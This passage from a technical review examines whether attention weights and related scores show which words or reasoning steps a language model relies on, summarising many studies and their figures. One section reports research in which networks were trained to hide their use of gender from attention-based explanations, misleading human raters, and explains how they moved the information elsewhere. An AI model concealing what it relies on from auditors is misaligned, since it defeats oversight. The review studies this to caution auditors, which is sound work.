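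The last column shows results for a network that processes each word separately before the attention layer, so each weight belongs to one word. Agreement was much higher for this network, which suggests that the recurrent network caused much of the disagreement by mixing information across words.

Jain and Wallace then kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the weights 100 times for each text. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", but shuffling them typically moved the output by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01, and often found weights that differed almost as much as the maximum possible. However, changing the weights did change the predictions for records that the model classified as showing diabetes, probably because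 a few words clearly indicated the diagnosis.

#### Removing the items with the largest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set selected attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. In networks that weight whole sentences, removing the sentence with the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84–90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision.

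They next removed items until the decision changed, either in order of attention weight or in order of the gradient with respect to each weight. For every network that mixed information between words or sentences, removing by gradient changed the decision sooner in at least 1.6 times as many documents as removing by attention weight did. In networks without such mixing, attention weights did about as well as gradients or better.

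This is stronger evidence than a correlation because both rankings are tested with the same intervention. But a long review may express the same opinion in many sentences, and rescaling gives more weight to those that remain. The decision can then stay the same after many removals, even if the original weights accurately describe what went into the sum.

#### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text. No trained network had produced those weights. An average IMDb review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings give the same result. They proposed four tests:

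1. Fix all the weights to be equal and retrain, to see whether the task needs attention at all.
2. Train the same network from eight random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway.
3. Give the weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately, to see whether they help it.
4. Train a complete adversarial network to match the original's predictions with weights that are as different as possible.

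These are the F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1:

| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Recurrent, adversarial | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.823 | 0.906 |
| Word by word, equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word, learned by itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
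| Word by word, from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped two news datasets because equal attention weights did almost as well on them as learned ones. We can't learn much by shuffling the weights of a network that barely needs to learn them. For records without diabetes, the weights already varied widely between ordinary training runs with different random starting points, which makes the alternatives found by Jain and Wallace less striking.

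The adversarial networks confirmed part of the original criticism. They matched the ordinary networks' accuracy with substantially different weights, although the differences were smaller than those from the text-by-text search. Their weights were usually poor guides for the word-by-word network, while the ordinary weights were good ones. (The last row uses more extreme adversaries than the third. On diabetes, that adversary's own score had already fallen to 0.690.)

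The results for the word-by-word network show that ordinary weights contain useful information about which words matter for the task, but not that the recurrent network relied on those words. An adversary's hidden states may carry the relevant information to other positions, and the word-by-word network can't use it there because it sees only the word at each position.

### What the existence of other weights shows

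Suppose two hidden states are the same vector, v. Their weighted sum is v whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. If the network used 0.9 and 0.1, then 90% of the sum came from the first state. Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that alternative weights don't refute the actual ones as a description of the computation.

But people usually take a highlighted word to mean that the network made its prediction because of that word, which is a claim about causal reliance. In the example, swapping the weights while holding the states fixed leaves the output unchanged, so the output did not rely on the first state getting the larger weight. This is another case of overdetermination. Jain and Wallace's shuffling test is therefore good evidence against treating weights as a measure of reliance, but weaker evidence against other uses of them.

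Whether gradients and leave-one-out scores are a fair standard for judging attention also depends on the question. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts a later objection that testing for agreement assumes one of the measures is nearly ideal, when many of them correlate poorly with each other. Jain and Wallace did find that gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other more than either did with attention. But they computed the gradients with the attention weights held fixed, which leaves out any effect a word has by changing the weights. Rankings of the words in long texts also include many irrelevant words, whose order is mostly noise.

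Leave-one-out is a better standard than gradients for judging attention weights, because it tests directly whether the output relies on a word by removing that word and rerunning the network. If attention weights disagree with the leave-one-out results, they are a poor guide to how the output changes when a word is missing. However, like deleting single reasoning steps, leave-one-out misses reliance on words that duplicate each other, because removing one leaves the other in place.

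### Networks trained to hide what they use

The experiments above used networks whose developers had no reason to disguise anything. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained networks to give little attention to chosen words while still using them. They added a penalty to the training objective:

R = −λ log(1 − m),

where m is the total attention on the chosen words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They picked tasks in which these words were necessary for the best accuracy. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians in short biographies, using data in which gender predicted the occupation. These are results with λ = 0.1:

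| Network and task | Attention on the chosen words, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Accuracy without the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, occupation | 50.3% → 0.08% | 96.4% → 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Recurrent, gender from pronouns | 96.8% → almost 0 | 100% → 100% | 63.3% |
| Recurrent, sentiment | 77.7% → 0.04% | 76.9% → 60.6% | 49.1% |
| BERT, occupation | 13.9% → 0.01% | 97.2% → 97.2% | 95.0% |
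| BERT, sentiment | 59.0% → under 0.01% | 90.8% → 90.9% | 50.4% |

Only the recurrent network on the sentiment task lost much accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues also showed three raters the words that attention highlighted in the recurrent network on the occupation task. With ordinary attention, the raters judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With manipulated attention, they judged that it had influenced none, although the network still used gender.

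The networks worked around the penalty in ways that match the problems described above. The recurrent network moved information about pronouns into the hidden states of neighbouring words. When the researchers set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero, the network still classified over 99% of the texts correctly. A simpler network that couldn't move information between words made the vectors of the chosen words longer, which offset their small weights. When the researchers set those weights to zero, its accuracy fell to about 50%.

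Nothing here suggests that ordinary training produces such deception. But an auditor can't treat a low attention weight as proof that a model didn't use the corresponding input, especially if the developer had a reason to make the weight low.

### From classifiers to models that reread their own text

The argument about value vectors applies directly to recent models because it follows from the attention formula, and Cunningham and Cirone's removal tests on such models support it. Mixing also occurs in these models and is probably a bigger problem, since they have dozens of attention layers.

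The correlations and the rates of changed decisions don't carry over to language models, because they describe networks with one set of weights per prediction. Serrano and Smith caution that multi-head attention and self-attention may behave differently. A language model has weights for every token it writes, in every head of every layer, and researchers have to decide how to combine them. Some heads may also matter little to the output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which most of BERT's 144 heads could be switched off individually with little effect. However, as with reasoning steps, two heads that do the same job can each look unnecessary when only one is removed at a time.

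Attention weights may still be useful when combined well. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, score input tokens by how consistently they receive the most attention across layers. They report that the score is about as faithful as more complex methods and takes 30% less time. This supports combining weights across layers, but not treating a single weight as a measure of importance.

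Generative models also provide some direct evidence that changing attention need not change behaviour. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention scores of punctuation and words such as "the" and "of" in every head. Attention to these tokens rose by 16–24%, but this had no clear effect on GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B, may have harmed Llama-3.2-3B and had mixed effects on OPT-1.3B. The models are small, and the researchers confirmed the increase only over short distances. The intervention also raised attention to a whole class of tokens at once, so it provides little evidence about attention to one important step.

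In one respect, attention is more informative in a transformer than in the recurrent classifiers. Pruthi and colleagues saw that a recurrent network can move information between words without using attention, but in a standard transformer, attention is the only component that moves information between positions while the model reads a text. If all later tokens gave a step zero weight in every head of every layer, the step could not directly affect the answer. The attention formula never produces a weight of exactly zero, but an experimenter can set weights to zero and measure what changes.

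A step can have a total effect on the answer through later steps even if the model gives it zero attention weight when working out the answer. In the pens trace, for example, the model may attend to step 1 while writing "36" in step 2, and then attend only to step 2 while working out the answer.

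## How well attention tracks reliance on reasoning steps

A long trace can have hundreds of steps, and resampling every one takes a lot of compute. Attention weights can be collected in a single run over the text, so researchers would like to use them to estimate which steps matter. They must first combine the weights from hundreds or thousands of heads into one score per step.

### Averaging over all heads

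The simplest score treats every head alike. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, use it in RACE, a system that tries to detect factual errors in a model's answers. Part of RACE checks whether each step of the reasoning contradicts the reasoning in other samples for the same question. Contradictions in steps that matter more to the answer should count for more, so RACE gives step j a weight w<sub>j</sub>:

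S<sub>j</sub> = (1 / (M L<sub>j</sub>)) Σ<sub>p</sub> Σ<sub>q</sub> Attn(a<sub>p</sub>, c<sub>j,q</sub>), and w<sub>j</sub> = S<sub>j</sub> / Σ<sub>i</sub> S<sub>i</sub>.

The answer has M tokens a<sub>p</sub>, the step has L<sub>j</sub> tokens c<sub>j,q</sub>, and Attn is the attention from an answer token to a step token, averaged over all layers and heads.

This assumes that all heads are equally informative and that a model relies on each step in proportion to the attention that step receives. RACE also assumes that two models attend alike, because it takes attention weights from a separate 8-billion-parameter model, which first condenses the trace to its main steps. This lets RACE check models whose internals aren't available, but the weights then reflect how the second model reads a summary of the trace.

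Wang and colleagues tested the attention weights only by how much they helped RACE detect errors. They measured detection as the percent chance that RACE gives a wrong answer a higher risk score than a right one. Replacing the attention weights with equal weights lowered this figure by only 0.20–0.55 points across five models (for example, from 77.6 to 77.1). They did not remove or alter steps to see whether the heavily weighted ones mattered more.

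*Reasoning Denoiser* (2026), which also aims to detect errors, adds up the attention to a step's tokens instead of averaging it. This can reverse the ranking of two steps. A step of 20 tokens with an average weight of 0.01 has a total of 0.20, while a step of 5 tokens with an average of 0.03 has a total of 0.15, so the longer step ranks higher only when attention is summed.

According to *Reasoning Denoiser*, repeated steps get low scores because attention tends to go to the later occurrence. This helps filter out repetition, but it can mislead someone measuring reliance, because the model may have copied the later occurrence from the earlier one.

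Average attention also favours recent text. In a five-day student project, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz compared average attention with resampling on traces in which models judged invented criminal cases. Recent sentences received the most attention regardless of their importance, and most of the important sentences received less than average. Attention and importance had a correlation of 0.23. Attention from the verdict sentence wasn't concentrated on the important sentences either, except in a few selected examples. The attention comparison appears to rest on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which the students resampled on only five cases with ten rollouts, so the estimate is probably very noisy.

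### Receiver heads

Averaging over all heads could hide a few that track important steps. Bogdan and colleagues looked for such heads in the same 14-billion-parameter model and 20 traces that they used for resampling. The model has 48 layers of 40 heads. Their procedure was:

1. For each head, average the attention weights over all pairs of tokens in two sentences. This gives one number for each pair of sentences.
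2. For each sentence, average the attention it receives from later sentences, leaving out those fewer than four sentences away.
3. Measure how unevenly the head spreads this attention over the sentences of a trace, using kurtosis, and average the result over all traces.
4. Call the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads.
5. Score each sentence by the average attention it receives from these heads.

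Leaving out close neighbours reduces the advantage of recent text. If v<sub>i</sub> is the average attention to sentence i, v̄ is the mean of these values and n is the number of sentences, then

kurtosis = [(1/n) Σ (v<sub>i</sub> − v̄)<sup>4</sup>] / [(1/n) Σ (v<sub>i</sub> − v̄)<sup>2</sup>]<sup>2</sup>.

Raising the differences to the fourth power makes a few extreme values count heavily. A head that gives an average weight of 0.10 to one sentence out of ten and 0.01 to the other nine has a kurtosis of 8.1, while a head that gives 0.10 to five sentences and 0.01 to the other five has a kurtosis of 1. Dividing all of a head's weights by ten would not change its kurtosis, so a head can count as a receiver head even if it gives earlier sentences very little attention in total.

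Bogdan and colleagues computed each head's kurtosis separately for two halves of the problems, and the values correlated at r = 0.67, so being a receiver head is a fairly stable property. The top 16 heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs. But the average for randomly chosen heads was 0.45, so most of this agreement isn't specific to receiver heads.

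Receiver heads attended most to sentences that made plans, expressed uncertainty or checked earlier work, and least to calculations. Plans and expressions of uncertainty also had high counterfactual importance in the resampling experiment, but checks had low importance. An 8-billion-parameter Llama showed the same ranking of sentence types with smaller differences. The researchers used the top 64 heads for that model because this made the differences more pronounced.

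They also ran the traces through a base version of the 14-billion-parameter model, which had not been trained on reasoning. The top heads in the reasoning model gave the most attended sentences 1.8 times as much attention as the top heads in the base model did. The comparison showed no such difference for Llama, so it is unclear whether training on reasoning produces receiver heads.

#### What a correlation of 0.22 means

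Bogdan and colleagues then compared the receiver-head scores with effects measured by resampling. For each sentence, they averaged the size of its effects on later sentences, again leaving out close neighbours, and correlated this average with the sentence's score from the top 64 heads. The rank correlation averaged 0.22 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.30) and was positive in 18 of 20 traces. Because the comparison used effects on later sentences, it doesn't directly show whether attention tracks effects on the final answer.

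A correlation of 0.22 is weak. If both scores followed a bell curve and we picked two sentences at random, the one with more attention would have the larger effect about 57% of the time.

Noise could be hiding a stronger relationship. Resampling estimates each effect from a limited number of rollouts, and attention scores depend on which heads the researchers include. The usual correction is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second),

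where a measure's reliability is the correlation between two independent repetitions of it. If both reliabilities were 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.22 would imply a true one of 0.44, and the more attended sentence would have the larger effect about 65% of the time. The actual reliabilities of the two sentence scores are unknown. (The 0.67 above is for the kurtosis of heads.)

A sentence's position could raise or lower the correlation. A head might split its attention between two earlier sentences that stand out at sentence 20, but among ten by sentence 100. This dilution lowers the scores of later sentences. But sentences also attend more to recent text, which raises the scores of sentences near the end of a trace because they are close to everything that follows them. Leaving out a few neighbours only partly corrects for this. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason for the two effects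 to cancel out. They report that exploratory checks gave no sign that position invalidated their findings, but they did not adjust the scores for it. Early sentences may also have larger effects because more of the reasoning is still undecided. Comparing attention and resampling only among sentences at similar positions would help separate these explanations.

Some later work assumes that receiver-head scores track influence. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), for instance, uses them to pick out the influential sentences in a trace. Because the correlation is 0.22, many of those sentences may have little influence.

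JeaniceK and colleagues also looked for receiver heads in the legal traces, using the same 8-billion-parameter Llama. They found heads with similar patterns, mostly in layers 19–31, and took this as a replication. But on mathematics, Bogdan and colleagues had found receiver heads concentrated in later layers only for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, not for this Llama. The student project supports the existence of these heads, but their location may depend on the task.

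### Removing the heads

To test whether receiver heads matter for reasoning, Bogdan and colleagues switched them off. They chose 32 mathematics problems that the model solved 10–90% of the time and ran it 16 times on each. For comparison, they instead switched off randomly chosen other heads, with the same number from each layer. Matching the layers matters because most receiver heads in this model are in later layers, where switching off any heads might be especially harmful.

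| Heads switched off | Accuracy without receiver heads (95% interval) | Accuracy without control heads (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% (56.0 to 72.1) | 64.1% (56.0 to 72.1) |
| 256 | 48.8% (39.3 to 58.3) | 52.7% (43.0 to 62.5) |
| 512 | 27.7% (17.2 to 38.2) | 37.3% (27.5 to 47.1) |

With 128 heads switched off, accuracy did not differ significantly from normal in either condition. With 512 switched off, accuracy was 9.6 points lower for receiver heads than for controls (p = 0.02). The gap was almost the same without responses that ran past the length limit (29% and 39%). In some late layers, more than half of the heads were among the 512 receiver heads, so the control group had to include some of them, which would tend to shrink the measured difference.

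The experiment is reasonable evidence that these heads matter more than others in the same layers, but it doesn't show that the sentences they attend to matter. A head processes every token, so switching it off also removes whatever it does with the question, the current sentence and nearby words. Losing any of these could explain the drop in accuracy. Another problem is that the researchers scored sentences with 16–64 heads, but switching off the top 128 had no clear effect. The 512 heads are more than a quarter of the model's heads, so many of them probably don't concentrate their attention much.

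The result of such a test can also depend on how the experimenter switches heads off. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compared setting a head's output to zero with replacing it by the head's average output. In a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, replacing the outputs of five "reasoning heads" with their averages lowered the score on a mathematics competition from about 60 to about 50, and doing the same to five other heads lowered it by the same amount. The researchers chose zeros for their main tests, partly because averages barely separated the two groups. They also argue that a suitable average is hard to define when problems differ so much in length and content.

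Smaller sets of heads can be important when researchers choose them by what they attend to. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. It ranked 128 heads by how strongly they attend to the part of the image that contains the evidence. In a multiple-choice test without reasoning, switching off eight selected heads lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 36.8%, while switching off random heads in the same layers left it at 52.6%. Those eight heads are about 6% of the 128, close to the 7% of heads whose removal made no clear difference in Bogdan and colleagues' experiment. The tasks are too different for a firm comparison, but attention to known evidence may be a better basis for choosing heads than kurtosis.

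### Blocking attention to one step

Attention suppression tests a sentence instead of a head. Bogdan and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Run the model over the complete trace and record its probabilities for the next token at every position.
2. Choose a sentence and prevent all later tokens from attending to it, in every layer and head.
3. Run the model over the same text again and record the new probabilities.
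4. At each later token, compute the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities.
5. For each later sentence, average the logarithm of this divergence over its tokens.
6. Repeat for every sentence in the trace.

An experimenter can block attention to chosen tokens by setting their scores s<sub>ij</sub> in the attention formula to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero. The remaining weights then add up to 1. The text never changes, so the method measures a direct effect, as this reference uses the term. The model still recomputes its internal vectors for the sentences between the blocked one and the answer, without information from the blocked sentence.

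Blocking a sentence completely is almost the same as deleting it and keeping the rest. The main difference is that later tokens keep their original positions. Both methods have the same weaknesses. A step can seem unimportant because another one repeats its result, and the model has to process text with a gap. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that such text is unlike the model's normal input. The gap itself may cause some of the measured change.

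Averaging logarithms can also make the method underrate links that consist of a single number. Suppose that blocking step 1 completely changes the model's prediction of "36" in step 2, with a divergence of 1, but barely changes its predictions of the other four words in "So there are 36 pens", with a divergence of 0.001 each. The ordinary average is 0.20, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives only 0.004. A sentence in which every word has a divergence of 0.01 would score higher, although none of its content depends much on the blocked step.

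#### Agreement with resampling

Bogdan and colleagues checked the method against their resampling measurements of how one sentence affects another. The average rank correlation was 0.20 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.27), and 19 of 20 traces had a positive correlation. For sentences fewer than five apart, the average was 0.34 (0.27 to 0.40).

They consider these correlations substantial because resampling is noisy and measures total effects, while suppression measures direct ones. The two kinds of effect should be more alike for close sentences, which have less text between them, and the correlation is higher for those sentences. But both measures may also give higher scores to closer pairs. When JeaniceK and colleagues deleted sentences from their legal traces instead of blocking attention, they found that each sentence depended most on the one just before it. Distance alone could produce some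 of the correlation, and comparing only pairs the same distance apart would show how much.

The method found plausible links between sentences in the earlier trace about the base-16 number. The strongest ran from the sentence where the model decides to check its answer of 20 digits to the sentence where it reaches 19, and then to the question of why the two answers differ. Others connected the first calculation of 419,430 to the later decision to check it and to the confirmation. This is only one selected trace, but the links are specific enough for readers to check against the text.

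Long-range links can also come from repeated wording. In one legal trace, sentence 3 had a strong effect on sentence 19, but both contained "The prosecution says" and "the threshold". JeaniceK and colleagues suggest that the model may simply have been better at predicting words it had already seen. When they removed sentences from the case description, the sentences that restated the same facts were affected most.

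Changing a step can affect later text without affecting the answer. Nikankin and colleagues deleted single steps, replaced them with filler, paraphrased them or substituted averaged activations. Deletion and filler generally changed the model's activations in later steps more than paraphrasing and averaging did. But the outcomes of the four interventions were highly correlated. The researchers attribute this to redundancy, since the model could usually recover the right answer from other steps. Wei and colleagues also report that their deletion-based scores predict a model's behaviour better than the suppression scores do. The next section covers that comparison.

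### Learning which heads to trust

Plain averaging gives every head the same weight, and receiver heads come from a guess about which patterns matter. Another approach is to measure the effects of removing text and learn which heads predict them. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, call their version AT2. The score for a step s is

score(s) = Σ<sub>l</sub> Σ<sub>h</sub> θ<sub>lh</sub> A<sub>lh</sub>(s),

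where A<sub>lh</sub>(s) is the attention that head h in layer l gives to the step's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The coefficient θ<sub>lh</sub> is how much that head counts.

Here is an invented example with two heads, whose learned coefficients are 0.2 and 2:

| | First head's attention | Second head's attention | Plain average | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
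| Step 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.02 |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn the coefficients once for each model:

1. Take 2,000 prompts and let the model respond.
2. For each response, block attention to a random half of the earlier tokens, and repeat this with 32 random choices.
3. Record the probability p of the original response each time.
4. Predict each result by adding up the scores of the tokens that remain.
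5. Adjust the coefficients to make the correlation between these predictions and ln(p / (1 − p)) as high as possible.

The training maximises the Pearson correlation, averaged over the examples, and takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of one run.

Removing a random half of the text also helps with overdetermination. Suppose the answer survives as long as either step 1 or step 2 remains. Removing one step at a time would give both an effect of zero. Random halves remove both steps about a quarter of the time, and the best-fitting linear scores are then 0.5 for each step. But AT2 can reproduce these scores only if some heads attend to both steps. If attention goes mainly to step 2, step 1 will still score too low.

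#### Results against plain averaging

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on documents supplied with a question and on the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model. They measured how far the log probability of the response fell when they removed the five highest-scoring pieces of text, and they computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities over new random removals.

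AT2 did better than plain averaging and gradients on both measures. It was about as good as fitting separate scores for each response, which takes at least 32 extra runs for each one. Plain averaging did especially badly for one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from a general set of problems worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. The useful heads were mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread across the layers of the other two models. Rules such as "use the middle layers" may therefore not carry over to other models.

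These results show that attention contains much more information about the effects of removing text than a plain average suggests. But AT2's training and tests used the same kind of removal, with the final response held fixed, so its scores predict the text's direct effects on that response. If a trace states the answer near the end, that statement may get most of the predicted effect, even if the model needed the earlier steps to reach it. Nobody has shown that these scores predict the results of resampling.

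#### Models that reason about images

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to four models that reason about images. Its method predicts how much the log probability of each reasoning step would fall if the model couldn't attend to a given region of the image. It again learns one coefficient per head from 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and actual effects. AttnLRP is a slower method based on gradients.

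| Model | Random scores | Plain attention | Learned weights | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Random scores reach a correlation of 0.3 rather than near zero, probably because they are all positive, so their sum rises with the number of visible regions, as does the probability of the text. Plain attention's correlation is therefore only about 0.1 higher than that from counting visible regions. The learned weights match AttnLRP in about a hundredth of the time.

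Kang and colleagues' learned weights were less accurate outside their training conditions. The correlation was 0.70–0.74 when they trained and tested on the same kind of task, but 0.53–0.65 when they tested on a different kind. They also trained only on examples with correct answers. In traces that led to wrong answers, which are often the ones people most want to examine, the predictions became less accurate after about 20% of the reasoning. The method scores regions of an image, so it provides no direct evidence about attention to earlier reasoning steps.

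### Using attention as a screen

Attention can still save compute if it is used only to choose which steps to test properly. *ThoughtFold* (2026) shortens traces this way. It ranks steps by the average attention they receive from the answer in one of the middle layers, then removes low-ranking steps and checks that the answer is still correct. An incorrect ranking wastes some checks but doesn't cause the method to remove a step that the answer needs.

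*ATTNPO* (2026) first tested individual heads on pairs of steps, one essential and one redundant, and measured how often each head gave the essential step more attention. The best heads were mainly in the middle and later layers, and combining several of them gave only limited gains. The researchers then took traces with correct answers from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and removed either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring 30% of steps, as scored by the best head. The model wrote a final solution from the remaining steps, and the researchers measured how often at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. Removing the high-scoring steps lowered this rate, while removing the low-scoring ones had little effect. This supports using a well-chosen head to find text the model can do without. The high-scoring steps may include those that state the answer, so the result is weaker evidence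 about which steps produced the answer.

Receiver-head scores would be a poor way to choose which steps to resample. Suppose an experimenter tests only the top fifth of sentences by attention score. With a rank correlation of 0.22 and bell-shaped scores, these would include about 30% of the top fifth by effect size, compared with 20% for a random choice. If the true correlation were 0.44, they would include about 41%.

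The most misleading way to read attention is to take a low score to mean that the model didn't use a step. An early plan or result can affect the answer entirely through later steps. High scores can also mislead, since a step may get one because it is recent or states the answer.

An experimenter can estimate how many important steps a screen misses by testing a random sample of the steps it rejected. In a trace of 144 sentences, testing the top fifth leaves about 115 untested. If 2 of 20 sentences sampled from this group matter, the screen has probably missed about a dozen, although a sample of 20 gives only a rough estimate.

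## Testing the measures against each other and against known cases

The measures in the previous sections often give different scores to the same step. Researchers can check a measure by removing the steps it ranks highest and seeing whether the output changes, by comparing it with other measures, or by applying it to cases where they already know what the answer depended on.

### Removing the highest-ranked steps

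A perturbation curve shows how much less probable a piece of output becomes as the experimenter removes more of the text that a measure ranks highest. For an output unit y, let R<sub>k</sub> be the k earlier units with the highest scores. The height of the curve at k is

log P(y | all earlier units) − log P(y | all earlier units except R<sub>k</sub>).

The curve rises quickly if the measure has found units that y depends on, so a larger area under it is better.

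Wei and colleagues used these curves to compare AttriCoT with other methods on four reasoning models and five datasets. They removed up to 20% of the units before each output unit and averaged the curves. The table gives the areas for GSM8K and the 14-billion-parameter distilled model that Bogdan and colleagues studied. The prompted models read the text and ranked the earlier units by importance.

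| Method | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| AttriCoT, removing single units and pairs | 219 |
| AttriCoT, removing single units | 217 |
| Attention suppression, without the logarithm | 182 |
| Attention suppression, with the logarithm | 169 |
| Prompted Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with a worked example | 154 |
| Prompted GPT-OSS-120B, with a worked example | 143 |
| The model itself, prompted with a worked example | 118 |
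| Attention-based method, with extra training | 111 |
| Attention-based method, without extra training | 87 |

AttriCoT with single removals beat attention suppression in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, but on the logic puzzles three of the four differences were smaller than the uncertainty in the averages. Attention suppression did better without the logarithm for all four models on GSM8K, and for Qwen3-8B the area rose from 99 to 161. This fits the earlier point that averaging logarithms can underrate links that consist of a single number.

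The test favours AttriCoT because it scores rankings with almost the same operation that AttriCoT uses to produce them. The first point on the curve is the same fall in log probability that AttriCoT measures for each unit, so no other ranking can do better there. Attention suppression measures changes in the whole next-token distribution, including those that don't affect the written token's probability.

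Removing more than one unit makes the test less circular, but it also exposes overdetermination. Suppose that deleting either step 1 or step 2 of the pens trace alone lowers the log probability of step 3 by 0.1, deleting both lowers it by 3, and deleting a sentence of the question lowers it by 0.5. A method that tests single units ranks the question's sentence first. Removing its top two units might then lower the log probability by only 0.6, although removing steps 1 and 2 would lower it by 3. AttriCoT also tests pairs, but this rarely helps because it samples only as many pairs as there are units. With 50 units, it would test a given pair of duplicates about 4% of the time.

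The low score of the attention-based method is weak evidence about raw attention weights. Wei and colleagues set a unit's weights to zero in one layer and used a short network to estimate the effect on the output. The table shows results for the best layer. Attention suppression also sets weights to zero, but it does so in every layer and reruns the whole model. The gap between 111 and 182 therefore mostly comes from changing only one layer and estimating the effect instead of rerunning the model.

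Nikankin and colleagues judged rankings of steps by the model's answer instead of the probability of the text. They removed steps starting with the lowest-ranked, put a step back if the model no longer usually answered correctly or the remaining text became implausible, and counted the steps left. A better ranking should leave fewer. They compared a ranking based on gradients, a ranking Gemini 2.5 Pro made by reading the text, and a random ranking, for five models on two sets of mathematics problems.

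Gemini's ranking left more steps than the random order in all ten comparisons. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, 42.5% of the steps remained with Gemini's ranking, 33.4% with the random order and 30.8% with the gradient ranking. The gradient ranking beat the random order in nine comparisons, but only by 1.7–4.0 percentage points. The random order does well partly because the procedure checks every removal, so even a poor ranking can end with a short chain. The test is therefore a weak way to tell good rankings apart, but Gemini's results still suggest that reading a trace is a poor way to rank its steps.

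### Comparing measures with each other

Two measures can disagree because one is noisy or because they measure different things. For instance, calculations score high with forced answers while plans score high with resampling, and both results can be right. To tell which is the case, a researcher can repeat each measure on new samples and apply the correction for noise from the previous section. If the corrected correlation between the two measures is still low, they probably measure different things.

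#### Scores based on text and on weights

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, compared text-based scores with a weight-based one. The text-based scores came mainly from early answering, inserted mistakes, paraphrases and filler. The weight-based score was the share of steps whose unlearning changes the answer. They trained a model to raise one score and checked whether the others rose too:

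1. Sample several chains of thought for each question.
2. Score them with one measure.
3. Train the model on the highest-scoring chains, or train it to prefer them to the lowest-scoring ones.
4. Score the new model's chains with every measure.

The experiments covered three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on OpenBookQA and LogiQA. Training on a text-based score raised the weight-based score in 40 of 48 cases, and training on the weight-based score raised text-based scores in 47 of 55. The four text-based scores moved together less reliably with each other than with the weight-based score. Training on one raised another in 96 of 144 cases, or two thirds, when half would be expected if gains and losses were equally likely.

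The ranking of the measures also depended on the question set. On OpenBookQA, training on the filler measure raised the weight-based score by 0.040, early answering by 0.033, paraphrases by 0.021 and inserted mistakes by 0.010. On LogiQA, filler again raised the score most, by 0.026, but early answering raised it least, by 0.008. All these gains are small on a scale from 0 to 1, though even training on the weight-based score itself raised it by only about 0.05 on OpenBookQA.

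Gains did not transfer consistently between some pairs of measures, including inserted mistakes and paraphrases, and the definitions of these two help explain why. A model scores well on inserted mistakes if its answer changes when a mistake is added to its chain, and well on paraphrases if its answer stays the same when the chain is reworded. A model that ignored its chain completely would get the worst possible score on inserted mistakes and the best on paraphrases. The two measures test different properties, so they can disagree without either being wrong.

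Scores that rise together after training may still rank traces or steps differently. In the examples Sun and colleagues examined, when text-based measures improved together, the reasoning usually also agreed better with the final answer. Training could improve that agreement, and so raise several scores, even if the scores don't identify the same steps as important. Their study is therefore better evidence about what to train on than about which measure to use for an audit.

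#### Early answering and counterfactual editing

Revalor, Rehman and Pal (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?*, scored how similar the reasoning is across 20 chains for the same question and checked that score against two measures of faithfulness. The first was early answering. The second was the share of intermediate steps that changed the answer when they were replaced one at a time with a counterfactual version and the other steps were kept. The table gives each measure's correlation with the similarity score.

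| Dataset and model | Early answering | Counterfactual editing |
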